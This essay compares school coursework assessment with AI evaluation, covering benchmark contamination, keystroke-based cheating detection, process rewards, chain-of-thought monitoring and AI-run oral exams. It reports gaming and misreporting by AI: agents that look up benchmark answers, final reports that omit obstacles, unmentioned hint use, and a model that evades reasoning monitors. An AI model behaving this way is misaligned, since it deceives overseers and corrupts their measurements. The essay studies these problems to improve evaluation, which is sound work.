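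Other models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. The models that did worse were not relying only on memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

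A model that scores as well on new questions as on old ones may still have seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best models either weren't contaminated or are good enough to solve the problems anyway. They lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap between the two scores, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. A test as easy as GSM8K can't reveal much about such strong models, because seeing the answers can hardly raise a score that would be nearly perfect anyway.

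A gap does not prove contamination either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems, or kept whichever version scored best on GSM8K. Schools do something similar when they coach pupils for a predictable exam.

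Unlike the completion test described earlier, a matched test estimates how much a model's score was inflated, but it does not show why. The size of the inflation usually matters more than its cause to someone who wants to know what a model can do.

### Questions from after the training data

Programming contests publish new problems every week, so evaluators can use these instead of writing their own. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 problems from three contest sites and records the date of each. A model cannot have trained on problems published after its training data ends, so evaluators can score it on those alone and use the older problems for comparison.

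A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the problems that the site LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none of those from September, the month the model was released. OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in November 2023, did worse on LeetCode problems from that month onwards than on earlier ones. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

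Some models' scores most likely dropped because they had trained on LeetCode problems. It is less likely that the later problems were just harder, because GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop, and all the models had fairly steady scores on problems from another site, AtCoder. The size of the drop is less certain, because the benchmark has only about 18 LeetCode problems for each month.

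Dated questions take little work to collect, but evaluators have to keep replacing them. To compare other models fairly with DeepSeek's, Jain and colleagues used only the 349 of their 511 problems that dated from September 2023 onwards. Each model with more recent training data makes more of the problems unusable. The method also depends on someone else publishing a steady supply of new problems with answers that a computer can check. Contests provide these for programming, and news provides recent facts for tests of web search such as LiveBrowseComp, but few other kinds of work have a similar source.

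Unlike exam boards, evaluators can give a new test to old models, as long as the developers still make them available, and compare them directly with newer ones. Last year's students will not sit this year's paper, so exam boards have to adjust grade boundaries to keep standards level from year to year.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of the faults and contamination it had found in it. The benchmark's tasks came from public software projects that many AI developers train their models on, so a model could learn the solutions without anyone intending to cheat. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model could reproduce a complete solution.

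OpenAI withdrew that recommendation on 8 July, less than five months after making it, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI checked the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In one broken task, the instructions asked for a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two.

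OpenAI's figures also raise a question about how the model reached 80.3%. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the tasks for OpenAI and judged 27.4% of them to be broken, including 4.1% with tests so lax that incomplete solutions could pass. A model that solved every sound task and every task with lax tests would score about 77%. To reach 80.3%, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks that OpenAI considered misleading, underspecified or too strict. The model may have guessed what the tests required or seen the solutions before, or OpenAI may have judged some tasks too harshly. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

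*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a newer test of 113 problems taken from private code and checked by human experts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced SWE-bench Pro with it in its rankings. Private code should reduce contamination, but a smaller test is less precise. If a model solves half of 113 problems, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, compared with less than 4 for 731 problems. DeepSWE therefore can't reliably separate two models with similar scores.

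### Who holds the questions

Secret questions protect a test only if whoever holds them can be trusted not to help a candidate. This became an issue in early 2025 for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI had gathered from mathematicians. OpenAI had announced a record score on it for its model o3. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 main problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Most of the mathematicians had thought only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

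Epoch AI admitted that it should have insisted on telling FrontierMath's contributors about OpenAI's involvement. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train models on the problems. OpenAI also denied using the problems to guide o3's development. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its word, but outsiders had no way to check. Even without training on the problems, a developer could gain an advantage by collecting similar ones or choosing the model version that scores best, as the results for GSM8K suggest.

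The holdout set was meant to provide that check, since a model that had benefited from OpenAI's access should do worse on problems the company had not seen. But the economist Paul Romer objected that OpenAI would see these problems too and only their solutions would stay hidden, and in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* he accused Epoch AI of going through the motions. His objection had merit, because a company that can read a problem can pay a mathematician to solve it. The set was also small, with 50 problems planned. If a model solved about a quarter of the problems overall, its scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

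OpenAI knew FrontierMath questions in advance, and its models took the test, as did rival developers' models. Exam boards also know the questions in advance, but they don't sit the exams. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can take that into account, but they cannot tell how much difference it made.

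In February 2026, mathematicians set a challenge for AI called First Proof, using research problems they had solved themselves. They withheld their solutions from every developer while entrants worked, so no model could have learned them from the web. But the organisers could not watch the work. A mathematician might have corrected a model's mistakes or picked the best of many attempts, and nobody could tell from the finished proof. Teachers watched the computer science students work, but the solutions to their tasks were already online. A written exam combines supervision with secrecy, and AI evaluators need both to know what a model can do alone.

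### What secrecy costs

When the help comes from a model's training, new questions work better than any remedy described so far. The evaluator does not need to see the training data or know whether it contained the old questions word for word, in translation or in a discussion forum. But new questions are expensive to write, and they can leak once they are used.

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private, but to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies that run those models. Although they believed that these companies do not usually train on such data, they kept a few extra problems unused in case this was wrong. An evaluator can avoid this risk by running a model on its own computers, but only if the developer provides a copy. Otherwise, the developer may see the questions the first time the model answers them, and the evaluator has to trust the developer not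 to use them.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. OpenAI found the extra space in SWE-bench Pro because it could read the instructions and the hidden tests. Outsiders cannot do this for a private benchmark, so they have to trust its owner to write fair questions as well as to guard them. To address this, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three independently developed open models reached 95%. They expected school mathematics to be too easy by then to distinguish new models, so publishing the questions would do little harm.

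## Keeping a record of the work, and giving marks for it

Setting a new task stops candidates from reusing old answers, but if the task lasts for weeks, it does not show who did the work. Exam boards therefore ask students and teachers to keep records during the work, from signed forms to research logs. Software can keep much more detailed records, including the time of every key press, and AI developers can save nearly everything an agent does. How much a record proves depends largely on who made it and what they stood to gain from it.

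### Signatures, notes and screenshots

The simplest record is a signature. Under JCQ's rules, students read a declaration before they start and sign it after handing in the finished work. They confirm that the work is their own, that they have referenced every source and acknowledged any use of AI, and that they have kept the work confidential. A student willing to submit someone else's essay will probably sign a false declaration too, so the signature is weak evidence of who wrote it. It mainly makes cheating easier to punish, because the student cannot easily claim ignorance of the rules.

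Teachers also sign a form. JCQ's instructions require them to confirm that the work is "solely that of the candidate concerned", but on the form they confirm only that they took all reasonable steps to make sure of this and that, to the best of their knowledge, the student acknowledged any use of AI. The weaker wording is more realistic, since a teacher who did not watch the work can vouch only for the checks. But a teacher who refuses to sign has to give the work zero and report the problem to senior staff, so a teacher with vague doubts has a strong reason to sign.

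Under the rules, teachers should also record the help they give and what each student contributed to group work. Students should keep a detailed record of their research, planning and sources. Both may leave things out. In QCA's 2005 review, only 15% of teachers recorded the extra help they gave, so a blank form could mean that a pupil had no help or that the teacher had not written it down.

The screenshots that students must hand in when they use AI have the same weakness. A student could submit a harmless conversation about sources and leave out the one in which a chatbot wrote the essay. These rules were already in force when Ofqual warned in November 2026 that it was increasingly hard to establish who had written unsupervised work, so Ofqual evidently did not think the rules were enough.

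Exam boards get a better record of spoken English. Schools must film the presentations of up to 30 GCSE candidates, including the questions and answers, and may not edit the films. In 2012, moderators had no recordings to check. A film shows who gave the talk and how well, although someone else may have written it.

### What keystrokes can reveal

A word processor can save successive versions of a document, so a teacher can see whether an essay grew over several weeks or appeared all at once. A keystroke log records when the writer pressed each key, so it also shows pauses, deletions and bursts of typing. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes such data as especially useful in supervised or computer-based tests, where detailed logs are available. But at home, a student can write in one program and paste the result into another.

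People tend to type less steadily when composing than when copying, because they stop to think and go back to change things. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, cite earlier research that used such differences to separate original essays from copied ones with 99% accuracy. They wanted to know whether timing could also reveal students who had handed a whole task over to AI, in programming as well as writing.

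They used logs from 1,447 writing sessions, in which people could accept suggestions from the early language model GPT-3, and from 219 programming sessions. They had no logs of people cheating, so they simulated some. A simulated cheat pasted in one to three blocks that made up at least 90% of an essay, then made light edits at a real writer's pace. A classifier caught almost all of these and mistook only one of the real writing sessions and one of the real programming sessions for cheating. (With so few programming sessions, the true false positive rate there could be as high as about 2.5%.)

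The researchers had decided what cheating would look like, which they acknowledge partly explains the result. A simple rule that flagged any burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated essays, so most of the task was to notice a large paste. Real students may paste less at a time or retype the text, and Davalos and Zhang accept that patient retyping would defeat a check based on timing alone. A large paste can also be innocent, for example if the student dictated the text or drafted it in another program. They conclude that a flag should lead to a conversation with the student and never serve as proof.

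Davalos and Zhang's classifier was much worse at separating ordinary use of AI from little or no use. They welcome this, since many students are allowed to use AI and should not attract suspicion for it. But it is a serious gap where the rules forbid undeclared AI text. People in the writing sessions kept 93% of the characters the AI inserted. A student could build most of an essay by accepting one sentence at a time, and the log would look much like any other. Programmers left only 14% of the accepted code suggestions intact, perhaps because they could run the code and see that it did not work.

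### Copying by hand

If a student types out AI text, the record of their work won't show a large paste. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics*, Mehta, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had 34 students answer questions alone and then, in a second session, type out answers from ChatGPT. Another 90 participants answered alone and then paraphrased AI answers as they typed.

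For answers that students copied word for word, one of the better programs had error rates of about 4% and 12% on the two kinds of writing. For paraphrased answers, the best program missed about 17% of the AI-assisted work and wrongly flagged about 17% of the honest work. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) also found paraphrasing harder to detect than copying. Even these results may be too favourable, because everyone wrote alone first. In the paraphrasing trial, the second session repeated the same questions, which could have changed how participants typed.

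The next table uses the formula given earlier for AI-text detectors to show how many of the flagged students would be innocent.

| Check | If 1% of students cheated this way | If 10% did |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging any burst of over 511 characters, to catch pasted essays | 63% | 14% |
| The best program for paraphrased AI answers | 95% | 65% |

The programs also did badly on unfamiliar data. Mehta and colleagues trained one on two older collections, in which people had retyped a speech or their own earlier texts, and tested it on the AI-assisted answers. It put almost everything in one category, misclassifying 95% of one kind of writing and 1% of the other. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, was still 72%, so a school that saw only that score might think the program worked tolerably well.

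Students could also fake the log. Mehta and colleagues generated false keystroke data, which substantially weakened their detectors. They then trained the detectors on forged examples, but this may not help much against a new method of forgery.

In *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, Condrey (2026) looks for a signal that would be harder to fake. Writers tend to pause before difficult passages because they are still working out what to write, whereas the speed of someone copying depends more on typing skill. Condrey reports that the correlation between text difficulty and pause length is 0.35 to 0.55 when people compose and below 0.15 when they copy. The two figures come from different groups doing different tasks, which could account for part of the gap.

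Seven keystroke measures together achieved an AUC of 0.83 on a collection of essays by 4,971 writers. This means the method would rate a genuine session as more authentic than a copied or forged one 83% of the time. It did better against simple pasting alone. Condrey, who works for Writerslogic, argues that a forger would have to match the pauses to the meaning of the text at every level, from single words to whole paragraphs. That may well be difficult, but an AUC of 0.83 is far too low for a school to accuse anyone based on the log.

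The writers in that collection were mostly university-educated adults, and Condrey warns that the method may misjudge children, slow typists, people writing in a second language and people with motor impairments. Comparing each student with their own earlier logs may not solve this. *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features*, which examined students' writing over time, found that most keystroke measures varied a lot for the same student from one task to another. Only a few basic timing measures were moderately stable, so a log that is unusual for a student may just reflect an unusual task.

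Even an accurate log covers only what happened at the keyboard. If a student gets the argument and evidence from a chatbot, then writes them up without looking at its answer again, the log will correctly show the student composing the sentences but not where the argument and evidence came from.

### Marks for the record

Records can also help teachers judge skills that the finished work does not show. Controlled assessment was supposed to test research, planning and investigation, but Ofqual observed in 2013 that markers still judged these through the end product, as they had with coursework. It concluded that the process skills could "only ever be assessed indirectly". In biology and chemistry, pupils had to do practical work to collect their data, but teachers did not have to record how well pupils did it, so a pupil with clumsy technique could earn good marks for a careful write-up.

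Assessors can give marks for the record, as AQA does with the production log in its project qualifications. If a course teaches planning, a log can provide evidence of it that an essay cannot. Students are also more likely to keep a log that counts towards their grade. Davalos and Zhang favour this approach and call grading the process alongside the product a "natural complement" to reviewing the timeline with the student.

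But a log that earns marks becomes a second product, written for the marker. Students have a reason to leave out a book that turned out to be useless, or to present a wasted afternoon as thoughtful decision-making. The mark also partly measures how well students describe their work, which may not be what the course is about, and those who plan well but write little about it lose marks. Ofqual's experts noticed a similar problem in science, where the long written tasks tested pupils' literacy more than their science.

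Marks also give students a reason to get help with the log. A chatbot can invent three abandoned research questions, and reasons for abandoning them, as easily as write the essay. If the same chatbot wrote both, their agreement is not evidence that the student did the work. A marker who finds the log convincing may even trust the essay more than if there had been no log.

Schools can make a log harder to fake by controlling when and how students write it. A teacher who reads and initials the entries every week prevents a student from inventing them all the night before the deadline, but the student can still get help each week.

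The alternative is for teachers to watch the process and judge it themselves. A-level students in biology, chemistry, physics and geology must demonstrate practical skills in at least 12 activities, and they receive a separate result that doesn't count towards the main grade. In 2013 AQA and another exam board, Pearson Edexcel, suggested reporting practical work in GCSE science separately too. When practical work carries no marks, teachers have less reason to judge it generously, but students also have less reason to do more than the minimum.

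### Reading the traces of AI agents

The software that runs an AI agent saves its tool calls and file changes automatically, as a keystroke logger would. The agent cannot normally keep them out of the log, although it may try. The model itself writes the chain of thought and the final report, so these are closer to a student's research diary.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of the automatic part. The researchers ran 21,730 attempts at nine benchmarks with nine models, then used a language model to help search the logs. They found that some agents had looked for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, and that some had charged the wrong credit card in flight-booking tests. They also found that one of the agent programs they had used contained, by mistake, examples from one of the tests in its instructions. This made the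 models' scores on that test unreliable, and nobody could have discovered the problem from the scores alone.

Many logs are too long for people to read, and an AI that reads them instead can miss or misinterpret things. The AI is most reliable when it searches for something specific, such as a visit to a page with the answers. Deciding whether an agent used what it found there takes more judgement.

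Most users never open the trace and rely on the agent's report at the end. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two tests in which the new models' reports omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra's did. The new models did about as well as the older one on most other alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions. A user who read only the report would have no reason to suspect that a file was missing, though an evaluator could still find the failed attempt to open it in the trace.

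### Hints that models do not mention

A chain of thought could reveal help that doesn't show up in the tool calls, such as an answer memorized in training, but only if it includes what influenced the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether it does.

Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, grading code that gave it away, or a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

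Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought disclosed its use of the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. For the hints that most resembled cheating, the figures were 20% and 29%. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in over 99% of cases. In five of the six versions, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

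METR's reply, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), accepts that a chain of thought should not be taken at face value, but argues that it is still useful. A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without any reasoning, so it does not need to write about it. METR gave models hints that took work to use, such as hints that required a calculation. The models then almost always wrote out the working. Even when they did not admit to using a hint, an automated reader could usually tell from the rest of the reasoning that they had.

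The two sets of results are compatible, and together they indicate that a chain of thought is more likely to reveal assistance when the model has to reason in order to use it. A model can give a memorised answer without any working, just as it can use Anthropic's simple hints, so a chain of thought with no sign of memorisation is poor evidence that the model has not seen the questions. An agent that has to find a weakness in the grading program and plan several steps to exploit it will probably need to write some of this down.

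OpenAI measured this more broadly in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), using 13 kinds of test. A monitor model tried to detect things such as whether another model had used a hint or cheated. The monitor's score was the share of real cases it caught multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly left unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. The keystroke program with an F1 score of 72% would have scored about 0.05 on this measure.

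Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and answers. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's results and be easier to monitor, though this took more computation. OpenAI found no large loss in monitorability from reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the scale it was then using.

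Those measurements are a year old, and newer models may behave differently. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Training a model against a record of its work can make the record less informative, because the model may learn to hide what the training penalises rather than stop doing it.

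### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Developers also have to decide whether to reward a model for the steps it writes or only for the result. Rewarding only the result, known as outcome supervision, is easy wherever a computer can check the answer. But it also rewards a model that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, just as a mathematics exam would if it gave no marks for working.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. One model was trained to imitate solutions that people had written out step by step, and another was rewarded only for correct final answers. Someone who marked only the answers would have thought the two models equally good, because both got between 22% and 24% wrong. But among the solutions with correct answers, about 20% of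 those from the model trained on answers alone contained faulty reasoning, compared with 11% from the model trained on worked solutions.

The best system used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions, and reduced wrong answers to 12.7% and faulty reasoning behind correct answers to 3.4%. A reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct learned to spot faulty steps almost as well as one trained on people's judgements of each step. On problems this simple, bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer, so the answers reveal a good deal about the steps.

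Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then used each to select the best of up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 competition problems. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems with the model trained on steps and 72.4% with the model trained on answers, compared with 69.6% when the researchers took the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment using the same solutions for both, and training on steps still worked better.

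Process supervision in this sense gives marks for written working. The people who labelled the steps judged whether each was correct, but they could not tell whether the model had reached its answer that way. A model that remembered the answer and then wrote a flawless derivation would earn full marks.

DeepSeek returned to outcome rewards with DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and a required layout, with no marks for individual steps. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek had tried rewarding steps, but found it hard to define a step or to check automatically whether one was correct. The model could also learn to earn higher scores from the reward model without reasoning any better.

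R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and switched between languages. For the final R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to follow but slightly reduced performance. A readable chain of thought can still leave out a hint, as R1's often did in Anthropic's experiment.

Outcome rewards work less well for mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore trained a model to grade whole proofs and list their faults. The grader could give the right score while listing faults that did not exist, so DeepSeek trained another model to check that the faults were real. It then rewarded a proof-writing model for good proofs and for assessing its own work accurately. The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120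 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students.

The steps of a proof are the product, so a marker who checks them is judging the finished work and doesn't need to know who produced it, how, or with what help. If the proof is in a formal language, a program such as Lean can check every step.

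## Questioning the producer afterwards

In an oral examination, or viva, an examiner asks the student about the finished work. This takes less time than watching the student do the work. It is also harder to fake than a research diary, because the student has not seen the questions and has no chance to tidy up the answers before giving them.

### How an examiner tests a piece of work

A good examiner asks about a decision that the work does not fully explain. Suppose a geography student surveyed shoppers on a Saturday. The examiner asks why the student chose Saturday, then how the results might have differed on a Tuesday morning. A student who planned the survey has probably thought about this already, while one who has only read the report has to work it out on the spot. If the answer is vague, the examiner can ask a further question.

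Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, give a real example from an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where an AI examiner questioned students about their own programs. One student had written a function that received a signal but did nothing with it, while another part of the program printed the output. The examiner asked why the function did not print the output itself. The student gave some practical reasons but missed the main one, that printing from such a function is unsafe, and got 3 out of 5. The examiner later asked how the program kept its output in order regardless of which signals were waiting. The student explained that the program always checked for signals in the same sequence, so their order of arrival did not matter, and got full marks.

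JCQ already suggests that teachers in England have a short conversation with pupils about their coursework. Denmark's education ministry has gone further and introduced oral defences of written work in upper-secondary schools, according to InternetUA's *Усний захист і повторні іспити* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports a similar move in business schools. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reviews 55 institutional AI policies, 21 of which mention oral checks or checks on the process.

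### Understanding the work and having written it

King's College London and University College London use vivas to investigate who wrote a suspicious piece of work. But a student can understand work that someone else wrote, so good answers are much better evidence of understanding than of authorship.

At Bar-Ilan, students were allowed to use AI, and the system assessed understanding and authorship separately. The exam score made up 75% of the grade and code quality 25%, so the authorship judgement did not affect it. One student's code showed strong signs of machine generation, but the student explained it well and scored 92 in the exam. Another could not explain a command in their own loop, said they had not written that line, and scored 69. The system recorded authorship as "not established" in 19 of 461 exams and left staff to investigate. The researchers could not tell how many of those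 19 judgements were right because they had no independent record of who wrote the code.

In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) knew who had written each paper. They gave 31 researchers a 15-minute written test on one of their own papers and another on a paper they had not written. An AI system wrote the questions and graded the answers. The questions asked, for example, why a method was suitable or when a finding might fail. The researchers averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the others. A randomly chosen score on a researcher's own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time.

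That is a clear difference, but the test would still wrongly flag many real authors. Payan and colleagues put its best false positive rate at about 20%. If 10% of papers came from people who had not written them, and the test detected every one, 64% of the people it flagged would still be genuine authors. Three participants did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. Another protested, "I made this up myself", when their answer about a method they had devised did not match the marking scheme.

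The test may also be easier to beat than these results suggest. Participants received the unfamiliar paper only the day before, did not know exactly what the test was for, and had little reason to study, whereas a cheat who expected a viva would prepare. One participant, who knew the research area, prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper, close to their 53.1 on their own paper. But another had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper and scored only 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper.

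Poor answers are ambiguous too. Sarne and colleagues cite research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners struggled to explain their own working programs. Researchers in the greCAPTCHA study sometimes could not answer a question because a co-author had made the decision. A viva can therefore give staff a reason to look at drafts and other records, but it rarely settles an accusation by itself.

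Marking students on their understanding avoids the need to prove authorship, but it changes what the assessment measures. A student may be able to explain a well-designed program but not design one. The GCSE programming project had this problem, because a student could learn a parent's solution on the way to school. If a course aims to teach design, the examiner also needs to ask for a new design or a substantial change to the submitted one.

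### Human examiners

Oral exams take a lot of staff time. Sarne and colleagues cite an introductory computing course in which 21 staff gave 628 students two five-minute exams each. The exams took about 180 hours, or 17 minutes per student. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, cite another case in which examining 40 students took 20 hours. Examining students in groups is quicker. Barba and Stegner (2026), in *The Conversational Exam*, examined 58 students in two days by having small groups write code and explain it as they went.

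Examiners also differ in how strict they are. Challen and Zilles cite research on a British clinical exam for doctors, in which the examiner's strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. A fixed script makes exams more consistent, but examiners then find it harder to pursue an unexpected answer, which is much of the reason for talking to the student.

Even a consistent examiner can ask only a few questions in a short exam. In the course with 628 students, the correlation between a student's two scores was only 0.34. At Bar-Ilan it was 0.31, although the same AI system examined everyone. Inconsistent grading was not the main reason for the low correlation. When the researchers graded 50 of the exams five more times each, the five scores were within 5 points of one another for 44 of them.

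The two Bar-Ilan exams covered different programs, so some students may have understood one better than the other. But if the low correlation were entirely due to chance, it would take about nine exams for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common minimum for important decisions. One short viva is better suited to finding students who cannot explain their work at all than to ranking the rest.

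### Exams run by AI

AI examiners greatly reduce the cost of oral exams. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes one at New York University that examined 36 students in December 2025 and 37 more the following spring. The students, who were taking a course on managing AI products, had handed in polished work, but many could not explain the decisions in it when their teachers asked in class. Ipeirotis told Fortune (2026) that the exam was meant to check, among other things, "Were you a free rider? Did you outsource everything to AI?"

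A voice agent asked each student about their project and then about a case study from the course. The exams lasted 22 minutes on average in the first group and 30 in the second. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 then graded each transcript separately on five criteria, read one another's scores and reasons, and revised their own. Claude combined the results into a final grade.

Grading cost about $0.29 per student in the first group and $0.96 in the second. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice agent, and without the subscription allowance, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the first group, or $21 per student.

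In the first group, all three models gave the same score on 29% of the criteria before they saw one another's grades and on 74% afterwards. In the second, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. The later figures are weak evidence that the grades were right, because models that have read one another's scores could agree on a wrong score. Before seeing the other models' grades, Gemini gave the first group an average of 16.3 out of 20 and Claude gave it 13.0. The course instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's, but the instructor accepted most of the lower scores after reading the reasons for them. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that they still need experts to grade the exams without seeing the AI's scores.

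The agent was also bad at choosing case studies at random. When told to pick one of eight, it chose the same one in 6 of the first 7 exams, so students could have warned their friends. For the second group, ordinary software made the choice, and no case came up in more than 22% of the exams.

Later trials used typed conversations instead of speech.

| Exam | Students | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
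| Human examiners, two five-minute exams each | 628 | About 17 minutes of staff time per student |
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos, spoken, AI-run | 36 and 37 | $0.29 and $0.96 per exam for grading, plus the voice subscription |
| Challen and Zilles, typed, AI-run | 11 | About $0.25 per exam |
| Sarne and colleagues, typed, AI-run | 247 | At most $1.37 per exam for the AI models, plus about 40 hours of an assistant's time in total |

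Challen and Zilles found that, as with human examiners, a very specific question may give away part of the answer, which the grader may then credit to the student. Their marking scheme therefore gives full credit only for points that students make without specific prompting. After reviewing the transcripts, they concluded that the system still needed to do more to separate the student's ideas from the examiner's.

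The Bar-Ilan trial provides the best evidence that an AI-run exam measures something the finished work does not. Students' oral exam scores had almost no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07) but a moderate one with their average grades in other courses (0.42). Code quality was unrelated to those grades, perhaps because AI had helped with the code. But the exam scores could partly reflect general academic ability, or skill at writing explanations, rather than understanding of the submitted code. Human examiners did not check the scores systematically, and all five appeals succeeded.

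### Nerves, fluency and coaching

Students at New York University mostly thought the exam tested their understanding, but did not enjoy it. Among those who answered the survey, 83% of the first group and 63% of the second found it more stressful than a written exam. The first group's examiner often asked several questions at once, interrupted pauses with "Are you there?" and spoke in a professor's cloned voice that students found aggressive. By the spring, the researchers had made it ask multiple questions less often and replaced the voice, which may explain why a smaller share of the second group found it more stressful. Unfamiliarity with oral exams does not seem to explain the stress, since all nine respondents who had taken one before still found this one more stressful.

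How well a student speaks can also affect the mark. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that marking fluency penalises students who stammer. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities may reward confident talkers without teaching anyone to speak well. One student in New York said the difficulty was sometimes putting thoughts into English under pressure rather than knowing the material. But some students with anxiety found the AI examiner less stressful than their usual exams.

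Typing removes some of these difficulties but may introduce others. At Bar-Ilan, students could take the exam in Hebrew or English and revise their answers before sending them. Those who wrote more tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44 on the three exercises. They may have had more to say, but slow typists could also have lost marks. Neither trial tested whether students with disabilities or second-language speakers received fair scores.

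An oral exam also needs supervision. The students in New York took theirs at home and recorded themselves, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos admit they could not fully prevent a student from getting answers from a second AI through an earpiece. Bar-Ilan used a room with cameras and a locked-down computer, but the instructor watched only about five minutes of each hour of video, so a student might still have cheated without being noticed.

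### Asking a model how it reached an answer

A viva works because students find it hard to explain work they did not do. Explaining is often easy for an AI model, which can explain a program that someone else wrote or give a textbook derivation of an answer it has memorised. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model produced the work.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's explanation of how it did a sum with what had happened inside it. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some parts of the model estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the way it had used.

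Other models also do arithmetic in unfamiliar ways. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B adds using circular representations of numbers, a little like counting forward on a clock face. A model learns to explain addition largely from people's explanations, which do not describe this method.

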